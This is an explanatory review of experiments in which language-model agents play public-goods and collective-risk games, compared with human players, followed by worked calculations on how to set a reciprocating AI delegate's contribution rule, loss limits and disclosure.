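Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text in reply to a written prompt. A researcher can have one play a public-goods game by putting the rules and the results of earlier rounds into the prompt and asking for a contribution. Researchers call a program that makes decisions this way an agent. In most of these experiments, every member of a group is a copy of the same model, a setup known as self-play.

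People start by contributing 40 to 50 percent of their endowment and give less as the rounds go on. Most AI agents do not follow this pattern. Many give the same amount in every round or give more over time, and some give almost nothing.

### The standard game

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had twelve models play the Zurich version of the game, with four players, 20 points each, a return of 0.4 and ten rounds. Eleven completed enough games to compare. Anyone can download the models and run any of them on one consumer graphics card. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

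| Players | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Zurich | 40% | about 10% |
| Simulated conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
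| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |

Eight of the eleven models initially contributed within ten percentage points of half the endowment, which Bin Tareaf took as the human starting level. By round ten, none was within ten points of the 15 percent he took as the human finishing level. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, and they started too low to fall much.

The match with people in round one may be weak evidence that the models behave like them. Half of the endowment is the middle of the scale, and Qwen3-14B gave that amount in every run, whereas people's contributions vary widely. The models' training data may also have included accounts of these experiments, a possibility that Bin Tareaf designed his benchmark to examine.

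The simulated conditional cooperators in the table are simple programs that follow a fixed matching rule. Their contributions fell much as people's do, so the set-up does not prevent a decline. Another simple program, which learned only from its own payoffs, lowered its contributions by 3 points in ten rounds. People who played Burton-Chellew and West's black box lowered theirs faster, so the program is weak evidence about how people learn.

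Teo (2026), in the single-author working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the same group size, number of rounds and return. He tested only Qwen 2.5 models, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied the prompt's wording, the randomness of the replies and other settings. In the human data he used for comparison, from 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell under a few combinations of settings, by at most 0.63 tokens a round, and all of these involved one small model with a competitively worded prompt.

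Newer models have replaced Qwen 2.5 and most of the others in the table. The Qwen3 models in Bin Tareaf's experiment, the direct successors of Qwen 2.5, came no closer to the human pattern.

### Do agents follow what others give?

Teo also gave the models a version of the strategy method. He told each agent the other players' average contribution, using eleven values from 0 to 20 tokens, and recorded its response to each value twenty times. The matching slope, k, rose with model size. Across different degrees of randomness, it was 0.12 to 0.23 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.25 to 0.34 for the one with 7 billion, and 0.47 to 0.70 for the one with 32 billion. The slopes for the 7-billion-parameter model are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Those for the largest model are at least as steep as the slope of the average Zurich schedule (0.425).

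The largest model therefore followed others about as strongly as people do, yet its contributions did not fall when it played ten rounds. Teo concludes that the model responds to a stated average but does not revise its expectations during the game. That may be true, but steady contributions do not prove it. Suppose four copies have a matching slope of 0.57 and start at 10 tokens. If each gives 4.3 tokens when the others give nothing, contributions stay at 10, because 4.3 + 0.57 × 10 = 10. If each gives 0.956 in that case, as in the average Zurich schedule, contributions fall towards 2.2. The outcome depends on the amount each copy gives when the others give nothing, *a*, which the slopes do not include.

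Self-play also removes one cause of the decline in human groups, which is that some players free ride or only partly match what others give. Copies of one model follow the same rule and tend to give similar amounts, so a copy seldom cuts its contribution because others gave less than it did.

A second test by Teo supports his interpretation better. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game that might continue after each round than when it described one with a known end. People typically give less in a known final round, but when the prompt pointed out that the current round was the last, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings.

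### Contributing when there is nothing to protect

In a collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster wipes out everything the players have kept, with a probability they know in advance.

An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units unless the disaster happens, for an average of 40 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster. The two amounts are equal when p is 50 percent. Below that, the group earns most on average by contributing nothing, and above it by reaching the target exactly.

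*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercially used models at eleven levels of risk. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed roughly 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 percent and none did at 10 percent.

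Huynh and colleagues say that the agents do not adapt, meaning that an agent's contribution hardly changes when the risk changes, even though the best contribution does. Four of the five models contributed even at a risk of zero, where contributions help nobody. Fear cannot explain this, though a player who is very afraid of losing everything might reasonably contribute 20 units at a risk of 10 percent.

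The table shows how many of its 40 units each agent contributed in four situations. A player who knew what the others would do and wanted to earn as much as possible would contribute nothing in all four.

| Model | No risk | No risk, prompt states that only own earnings matter | Five partners who always give 0 | Five partners who always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
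| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

In the last two columns, the partners were scripted players and the risk ranged from 10 to 90 percent. The target is unreachable if all five partners give nothing, and they reach it without the agent's help if each gives 4 units every round. The agents did not know that their partners followed a script, so some early contributions make sense as a way to learn how the partners would play. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the point where nothing they did could affect the outcome.

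The second column shows that much of the giving at zero risk depended on the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues added a goal, which the standard prompt lacked, three of the four models that had contributed at zero risk stopped or cut back sharply. But stating the goal did not make most of them weigh the risk. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at a risk of 10 percent (7.7 units) to an equal share at 90 percent (20.1).

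When asked separately whether contributing an equal share or nothing would earn more, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but their contributions stayed the same. A correct answer to a comprehension question is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will play.

For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner it played with explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, and risk explained at most 5 percent. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much more when its partners were generous, as a conditional cooperator would. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B gave less. These three might still match others in a linear game, because a player in a collective-risk game has less reason to contribute when the others are already reaching the target.

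Groups can also fail when their agents have different habits. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target when the risk was above zero, usually with each agent giving exactly 2 units per round. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually gave nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a shortfall.

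That agent still earned more than the others in its group, since a player who contributes less always keeps more. In a simulation where agents copied whichever model earned more, this process favoured Qwen3-235B in a population of six. At a risk of 90 percent, groups selected this way reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of a model picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly drawn groups, the same process favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

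These models are the newest in any of the group experiments described here, but none is its maker's most capable. Each model played only ten games per condition.

### Agents whose contributions fall

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found clearer cases of free riding. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. Each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without those options.

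Each group multiplied its pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among its members. If all seven agents joined the same group, each member got back 0.23 tokens for every token contributed. This return is lower than in Zurich, so the game doesn't directly test the standard decline. The game copies a 2006 experiment with people, in which participants moved to the group with punishments and rewards and gave an average of 18.3 tokens.

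| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or less | Pattern over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | Rising or high |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | Rising or high |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | Rising or high |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | Rising or high |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | Falls to zero |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | Swings up and down |
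| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | Flat |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | Flat |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | Swings up and down |

The reasoning models contributed less, but only o1-mini showed a steady decline. When the researchers let o3-mini reason for longer, its average contribution rose, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview. Reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning itself caused the lower contributions.

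The agents had to justify each decision in writing. Agents whose contributions fell were more likely to cite game theory or the advantage of living off the others. In one round, o1-mini wrote that the other agents had been giving around 10 tokens and that it should therefore give 0, whereas a conditional cooperator would have contributed too. If the written reasons reflect how the model chose, which is uncertain, its contributions fell because it calculated that it would earn more by giving less, not because the others' contributions disappointed it.

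Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these models between January and March 2025, and newer ones have since superseded all of them.

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), the decline in contributions was closer to the human pattern. Groups of three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o, all since superseded, played ten rounds in English or Vietnamese. Each agent could contribute 10 points or nothing. The pool was multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so each agent got back 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 points per point contributed. About 40 to 60 percent of agents contributed in the early rounds, with higher rates when returns were higher, but few contributed by the end.

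The cause of the decline is hard to identify because the researchers also instructed the agents to be cooperative or selfish. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2 percent of the time, so most of the decline must have come from the cooperative ones. Those agents may have reacted to others who kept their points, or stopped contributing because they knew which round was the last. The averages come from only six to ten runs per model.

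Last-round behaviour seems to differ between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 38 games, including four-player public-goods games with returns of 0.8, 0.5 and a lower value. According to Teo, the 25 models in that study stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end, but his own Qwen models did not. Teo suggests that reasoning backward from a final round may require larger models than he tested.

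Punishment raises contributions among people but did not reliably raise them among agents. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between punishing and rewarding, and every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward.

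### Changing the wording, the language or the model

If small changes to a prompt alter how an agent plays, a result from one prompt may not hold for another. In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues reworded the prompt in two ways without changing the rules. Four of the five models contributed almost exactly what they had before, but Grok 4.20's contribution fell from 35 units to 21 under one rewording. The researchers also deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, and Qwen3-235B's contribution rose from 18 units to 35.

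Even the formatting of a prompt can affect how much an agent contributes. Bin Tareaf found that describing the character an agent should play in a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's public-goods contributions by 21 percent of the endowment. Across three of his games, changes that presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as a selfish character or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

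Some findings held up better. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and retold the game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still became a free rider.

The effect of language is harder to judge. In the three-player game, contributions fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in five languages, using a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma with all payoffs multiplied by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling leaves the best choice unchanged, but it changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the size of the effect depended on the language.

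Oddly, when no payoff in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt told them to be selfish than if it told them to be cooperative. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. The language comparison is flawed because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward, so part of the difference between languages may come from contradictory instructions.

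Differences between models are larger still. Teo reports that cooperation in Affonso's study varied 48-fold between models. In Bin Tareaf's standard game, average contributions in the final round ranged from nothing to the entire endowment. Findings about one model are therefore a poor guide to how other models will behave, including its own successor.

### People and machines in one group

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested whether people contribute differently when they believe one member of their group is an AI. Each group had three people and one computer player, which the researchers described to participants as either a human or an AI. This player was a simple script, not a language model. It always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before.

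The 236 participants played ten rounds with 100 tokens each and a return of 0.375 per token. They saw the group's total after each round but not individual contributions. Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the fourth player had. On average, they were 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher. The researchers had expected people to give less alongside an AI.

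The test treats each participant as a separate observation, although people in the same group influence one another. With only about 80 groups, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test implies, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. Forty-four participants doubted that the group was as described, but excluding them did not produce a significant difference.

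Mutzner and colleagues argue that people respond to the group's behaviour and not to the identity of its members. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than for the second. Participants gave only 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had given in the previous round. The scripted player's behaviour also made no clear difference. Replacing a player who gives nothing with one who gives 100 tokens raises the average each participant faces by 33 tokens. If people followed that average as closely as the Zurich schedules suggest, they would have given about 14 tokens more. Mutzner and colleagues think the two other people in the group diluted the effect.

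People may behave differently if they can see what the AI gives or if most of the group is machines. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less than they did with humans. Letting them punish one another raised cooperation but did not close the gap, while letting them use both punishments and rewards did.

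Artificial agents can also raise cooperation when they play in people's place. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups reached the target more often when participants delegated their decisions to an agent than when they made the decisions themselves. The gain was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. In the mixed groups that succeeded, the people mostly contributed more in the early rounds.

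## How should an AI delegate that reciprocates be calibrated?

An AI agent that decides on someone's behalf is a delegate, and that person is its principal. People who share the cost of a common project could each send a delegate that contributes when the others contribute and holds back when they don't. Someone has to choose the delegate's matching slope, k, which sets how closely it follows the others' contributions, and its margin, a, which is how much it gives when they give nothing. Together, k and a determine whether contributions in a group of delegates decline as they do in groups of people.

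The delegate considered here follows the rule

contribution = a + k × (the others' average in the last round)

but never gives less than 0 or more than 20 tokens. A few lines of ordinary code can follow this rule exactly. A language model might not, since most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested barely changed their contributions when the stakes changed.

The calculations in this section are this reference's own. They assume the standard game, in which four players have 20 tokens each and every token contributed returns 0.4 points to each player. The delegates see what the others gave in the previous round. They contribute all 20 tokens in round one because there is nothing to match yet. If all four players give the same amount x, each earns 20 + 0.6x points.

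### Four settings

The delegate could copy the schedule its principal filled in, such as one like the average Zurich schedule. It could instead copy how people actually play, which combines that schedule with the extra weight that Fischbacher and Gächter found people put on their beliefs. It could also match the others' contributions exactly, or follow them slightly less closely and add a margin. The table also shows the last setting without the margin.

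| Setting | a | k | Tokens each gives in round ten | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated schedule | 0.956 | 0.425 | 1.7 | 22.9 |
| Behaviour in play | −0.24 | 0.769 | 0.9 | 24.4 |
| Exact matching | 0 | 1 | 20 | 32 |
| Matching with a margin | 2 | 0.9 | 20 | 32 |
| The same without the margin | 0 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 27.8 |

Four delegates with the average stated schedule contribute only 5 tokens each by round three and settle near 1.7. Each then earns about 21 points a round instead of the 32 they could have earned. Delegates that copy the students' behaviour in play reduce their contributions more slowly because their slope is steeper, but nothing stops the decline, so they end up lower. If they also revised their expectations as gradually as the students did, their contributions would fall more slowly still and would be 5.7 tokens in round ten.

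With k at 0.9 and no margin, contributions fall by a tenth every round, reaching 7.7 tokens in round ten and 7 in round eleven. A margin of 2 tokens exactly offsets this reduction at the maximum contribution of 20 tokens, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.

Delegates that match exactly also stay at 20 tokens, but only because they started there. If they opened with 8, as the Zurich students did on average, they would keep giving 8 and earn 24.8 points each per round. Delegates with the margin would raise their contributions from 8 tokens to about 15 by round ten.

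### Free riders in the group

The delegate loses points on the margin when the others don't respond. If all three give nothing, it keeps giving 2 tokens a round and loses 0.6 points on each, or 1.2 points a round. The next table shows where contributions settle when one or more members always give nothing and the rest use a = 2 and k = 0.9.

| Free riders in the group | Each delegate gives | Each delegate earns | Each free rider earns |
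|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 18.8 | 20.8 |

With one free rider, each of the three delegates has two partners who give x and one who gives nothing, so x = 2 + 0.9 × 2x/3, which gives x = 5. Each delegate still earns one point more than if nobody gave anything, because when all three give a token, each gets back 1.2 points. With two free riders, each of the two delegates gets back only 0.8 points when both give a token, so they would do better to stop giving.

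Exact matchers would lose less to free riders, because they give nothing once the others give nothing. But a single free rider still drives exact matchers' contributions down to almost nothing, as in the earlier example, and then everyone earns about 20.

A delegate may also be the only one in a group of people. If the other three follow the average stated schedule, a delegate with the margin settles at 3.9 tokens and the people at 2.1. This raises contributions a little compared with a delegate that copies the average schedule, but its principal earns 20.2 points a round instead of 21.0, while each of the other three earns about a point more. The same setting brings a group made up only of delegates to 32 points.

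### When a selfish member gains by contributing

A free rider who earns 26 points against three of these delegates could earn 32 by contributing everything, so a patient selfish member might contribute. Whether contributing earns more depends on how steeply the delegates' contributions rise with those of others.

Suppose she gives one extra token, once. Each delegate sees the others' average rise by a third of a token and gives k/3 more in the next round, so the three together give k more. In the round after that, each delegate responds to the extra tokens of the other two delegates, and together they give 2k/3 times as much extra as the round before. The response keeps shrinking by that factor. Added up over a long game, one token from the selfish member draws

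k + k(2k/3) + k(2k/3)² + … = 3k / (3 − 2k)

tokens from the delegates. As calculated earlier, she needs 1.5 tokens to break even. Setting 3k / (3 − 2k) equal to 1.5 gives k = 0.75.

Above that slope, a selfish member who expects many more rounds does best by contributing. At k = 0.9, each token she contributes leads the others to contribute 2.25 more tokens in later rounds, which leaves her 0.3 points ahead. At the slope of the average stated schedule, they contribute only 0.6 tokens more. The slope in actual play, 0.769, is barely above the threshold, and she would need five rounds to recover the points she gave up. The threshold also depends on the return. It falls to 0.46 if each token returns 0.6 points to each member, as in Gächter and Thöni's game, and rises to 0.91 if it returns 0.3.

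This result holds only if the selfish member knows the rule or can work it out from what she sees, and only if enough rounds remain. At k = 0.9 she needs three more rounds, so in a ten-round game she would contribute through round seven and then stop. Contributions hold up better if nobody knows which round is the last.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

The analysis so far assumes that delegates see one another's contributions accurately. In practice a payment may arrive late, or a delegate's records may omit work that a member contributed. Suppose four exact matchers are giving 20 tokens each, and a fault reduces one contribution to 8. As the delegates respond to one another, the group settles at 17 tokens each, the average for the round with the fault. Each principal then earns 1.8 points less per round. A later error in the other direction can't make up the loss in a group at the 20-token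 maximum, because nobody can give more. With k at 0.9 and a margin of 2, the shortfall from 20 instead shrinks by a tenth each round.

A steady misreading does more damage than a single one. A delegate that registers only 95 percent of what the others give has an effective slope of 0.95k. Four exact matchers with this fault would drop from 20 tokens to 12.6 by round ten. Delegates with the margin would settle at 13.8, and would need a margin of 2.9 tokens to stay at 20. In general, staying at 20 requires a margin of 20 × (1 − effective slope). Misreading also weakens a selfish member's incentive to contribute. If delegates with k at 0.9 register only four-fifths of what the others give, their effective slope is 0.72, and she no longer gains by contributing.

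Game theorists have studied the same problem in the repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The best-known reciprocal strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they keep alternating defections until another mistake breaks the pattern. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) call this the echo effect, Robert Axelrod's term, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*.

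Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed generous tit for tat as a remedy in 1992. Sigmund summarized the advice for Discover magazine as "Never forget a good turn, but try occasionally to forgive a bad one." The strategy forgives a defection with a probability of about 30 percent, according to the evolutionary biology website Frozen Evolution.

The probability of forgiving should not be much higher, because a player could then gain by defecting. A player who defects once against a cooperator and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points in that round and loses 3 in the next if the partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability q, her expected loss is 3 × (1 − q), which exceeds her 2-point gain only if q is below one-third.

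A delegate that forgives a share q of every shortfall gives the others' average plus q × (20 − the others' average), so its rule has the same structure, with a margin of 20q and a slope of 1 − q. Forgiving a tenth gives a margin of a = 2 and a slope of k = 0.9. The slope must stay above 0.75 for a selfish member to gain by contributing, so the delegate must forgive less than a quarter. At exactly a quarter, the margin is 5 tokens, three delegates with one free rider settle at 10 tokens each, and the free rider earns 32 points, the same as if she had contributed everything.

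How much to forgive also depends on the partners. In tournaments and simulations, Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit for tat did very well against players that had not adapted to mistakes, but that a contrite version restored cooperation faster among players that had. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the partner's retaliation without answering it. A delegate can do the same by keeping a record of its own failed payments and ignoring the drop in contributions they caused. A free rider gains nothing from this, so the delegate loses less than it would by allowing a margin.

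Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity with human participants, which earlier research had rarely done. In each round, participants chose how many coins to give a partner played by a computer program. Errors sometimes made one side receive fewer coins than the other had intended to give. These errors reduced cooperation when the program returned exactly as many coins as it had received, but cooperation recovered when it returned one more.

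In the public-goods game, a delegate with a = 1 and k = 1 gives one token more than the others' average. Against three free riders, it loses only 0.6 points a round, half as much as a delegate with a = 2 and k = 0.9. It also keeps giving 20 tokens when it misses 5 percent of what the others give. Its weakness is that three such delegates keep giving 20 as long as the fourth member gives at least 17, so a selfish member can hold back three tokens without reducing the others' contributions. Delegates with a = 2 and k = 0.9 give less as soon as anyone gives less than 20.

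Evidence from pairs is an imperfect guide to groups, as Van Lange and colleagues point out about tit for tat. Giving less in a pair hurts only the partner who gave less, but in a group of four it also hurts the two members who did nothing wrong, so mistaken retaliation does more harm.

### What people choose when they instruct delegates

People don't necessarily give a delegate the same instructions they would follow themselves. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports experiments in which people cooperated more when programming self-driving cars than when driving themselves. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). De Melo and colleagues attribute the difference to short-term selfish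 rewards being less salient to people when they program a car than when they drive it.

People may act more fairly when they delegate mainly because they decide in advance, rather than because a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) review a related experiment by de Melo in which people were as fair under the strategy method, with no mention of a program, as when they programmed an agent. In Zurich, though, people gave more in play than their contribution tables implied, so deciding in advance does not make people more generous in every game.

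Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the collective-risk game described earlier at a risk of 90 percent. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when people picked one of five ready-made agents to play for them and seven of eight when they configured an agent themselves. With so few groups, a gap this large would arise about one time in six even if delegation made no difference.

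Of the 48 people who configured an agent, 31 percent had it give 2 units in every round regardless of what others did. Another 41 percent chose some form of compensation, in which the agent gives more when the others fall short. Only 10 percent chose reciprocity, and 8 percent had the agent give nothing. Compensating makes sense when the group must reach a target, because everyone can lose their savings if the group is one unit short. A linear game has no such target, so an agent that gives more when others give less would just reward free riders. A delegate may therefore need very different rules for the two kinds of project, even if the principal's attitudes are the same.

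Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger version with 460 people in groups of four, a target of 80 and a risk of 50 percent. Participants either played for themselves or programmed a delegate, which could base its contributions on the others' average in the last round and switch to a second strategy once the pool reached a chosen level. About nine in ten delegates had a first strategy that responded to the others. People who delegated contributed more often but also missed the target more often. When players could give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins a round, 91 percent of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of the groups of delegates. Earnings were also less equal among people who delegated.

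Terrucha and colleagues then ran a second game. People whose delegates had failed in the first game raised their contributions, while groups that had played for themselves and failed gave less, though there were only seven such groups. The researchers suggest that people who delegate may mistake a partner's low contribution for a programming error, or may care more about the task than about reacting to each other. Either would help a delegate in a linear game, where imprecision matters less because there is no target to reach.

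The way a principal gives instructions can change what they ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people earned one cent for every point reported from ten die rolls that only they could see. Those who reported the rolls themselves were honest 95 percent of the time. Others had a machine report for them. When they had to specify a report for each of the six possible results, about 75 percent chose honest rules. Another group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", so they could ask for dishonest reports without spelling out a lie, and only about 15 percent of them were honest.

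The 15 percent probably exaggerates the effect, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, even the next notch on the dial. But it is hard to explain such a wide gap by this alone. Free riding differs from lying, and nobody has shown that a dial has the same effect on contributions. It is still safer to have the principal choose a and k directly and see a table of what the delegate will give at each average.

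### Should the delegate copy the shortfall or correct it?

Most people contribute less than the others in their group do. A delegate that copies this tendency reproduces the decline in contributions seen among human players, while one that corrects it spends more of the principal's money than she would have spent herself.

The case for copying the principal starts with the fact that the money is hers. Her shortfall may be a preference rather than a mistake, and a delegate has no standing to overrule it. If hers is the only generous delegate in the group, she loses 0.8 points a round by the earlier calculation, and the gain goes to people who never asked her for it. If she is a free rider, a delegate that corrected her shortfall would be contributing against her clearest wish.

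One reason to correct the shortfall is that it leaves the principal herself worse off. If all four members send delegates that follow the average schedule, each member earns 21 points instead of the 32 she could have earned. Very few people would choose that outcome if shown both. Part of the shortfall may also be caution about free riders hidden behind an average, as Cheung's experiment suggests, and a delegate that sees each member's contribution doesn't need that caution. The delegate also has no single pattern to copy, since the principal's contribution table, her behaviour in the first rounds and her instructions to a machine may all differ.

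The correction should not go as far as giving everything. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents that could send them messages. The agents were selfish, fully cooperative or fair. People cooperated with the fair agents as often as with other people, but less often with the selfish or fully cooperative ones. Fully cooperative agents give their partners no reason to cooperate in return, and the slope calculation implies the same for a delegate that always contributes everything.

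A principal may have matched others because she wrongly thought it would earn her more, as many participants in Lausanne did. If she has the average schedule and the others give 10 tokens, a delegate that copies her would give 5.2 tokens and lose 3.1 points in a single round, all because she believes this makes her money. Copying her then serves neither her interests nor fairness, and the correction would be to give less, not more.

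But her belief that contributing earns her more is correct if the other three members have delegates with a slope of 0.9 and many rounds remain. A selfish principal in such a group would want a delegate that gives everything until the last few rounds. So a confused principal needs an explanation of the situation her delegate will be in, and the best setting depends on her aim and on how the others play.

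An explanation may not change much, since the one Granulo and colleagues gave their students in Munich had little effect. The software could check the principal's understanding at set-up by asking what the delegate should do if the other members were computers that give random amounts and gain nothing. A principal who still wants the delegate to match them has probably misunderstood, and the software should explain again before it spends anything.

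The most defensible default is to let the principal choose between her own schedule and the version that adds a margin, after seeing what each would earn her. The comparison could cover a group of similar delegates, a group of ordinary people and a group of free riders. If she then picks the more generous version, the delegate is carrying out her decision. Without that step, the developer has decided for her to contribute more of her money.

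### Loss limits and renewed consent

The principal can know the worst case before she agrees. Over ten rounds, with a total endowment of 200 points, the delegate with a = 2 and k = 0.9 can lose at most 22.8 points compared with keeping everything. It loses 12 of these by opening with 20 tokens and the other 10.8 by adding the margin in the next nine rounds. Partners can't raise the loss by luring the delegate with contributions and then stopping. Each token they give earns the principal 0.4 points and draws 0.3 tokens from the delegate in the next round, which cost her only 0.18 points.

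If a worst-case loss of 22.8 points is too much, the best way to reduce it is to lower the opening contribution. Opening with 10 tokens cuts the worst case to 16.8 points, and a group of four such delegates would still climb to about 16 tokens by round ten. A delegate could also drop the margin once its losses pass a limit. That limit should allow for a few mistakes, because a delegate that withdraws after one bad round brings back the problem the margin was meant to solve.

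A limit on losses doesn't protect a principal from unfairness. In the group with one free rider, each delegate's principal earns 21 points, more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed, so the limit never takes effect even though the free rider earns 26. Some principals will mind this enough to prefer that nobody contribute, which in Fehr and Schmidt's model happens when a player's dislike of being behind, α, is above 0.6. These principals need a second limit, on how far their delegates may let others get ahead of them.

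Volk and colleagues found that many people change type within a few months, so consent also goes out of date. But delegates may be useful partly because they can commit to a plan, and a principal who can change the rule after every disappointing round is in effect playing the game herself again. Letting her revise the rule between projects, but not during one, would address both concerns. Terrucha and colleagues ran their second game this way, and people who had failed raised their contributions in it.

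Many people may not want a delegate. Most participants in the experiments by Fernández Domingos and colleagues said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had configured their own agent were more likely to say they would delegate again.

### What the other members should know

A slope above 0.75 gives a selfish member a reason to contribute only if she knows about it, so publishing the rule is part of how it works. Wolff's participants gained little from seeing one another's schedules because they still had to guess what the others expected. Members don't have to guess what a delegate will do, since its next contribution follows from numbers that everyone can see. Publication also shows people exactly how much they can withhold before the delegate contributes less, which is a reason to prefer rules that respond to any shortfall from full contribution.

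People tend to cooperate less with machines than with one another, so disclosing that a machine is making the decisions can reduce cooperation. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants reciprocated much more with a machine when they knew that a person received its earnings. To limit the loss of cooperation, a delegate should therefore also disclose that it has a principal who gains or loses depending on what the others do.

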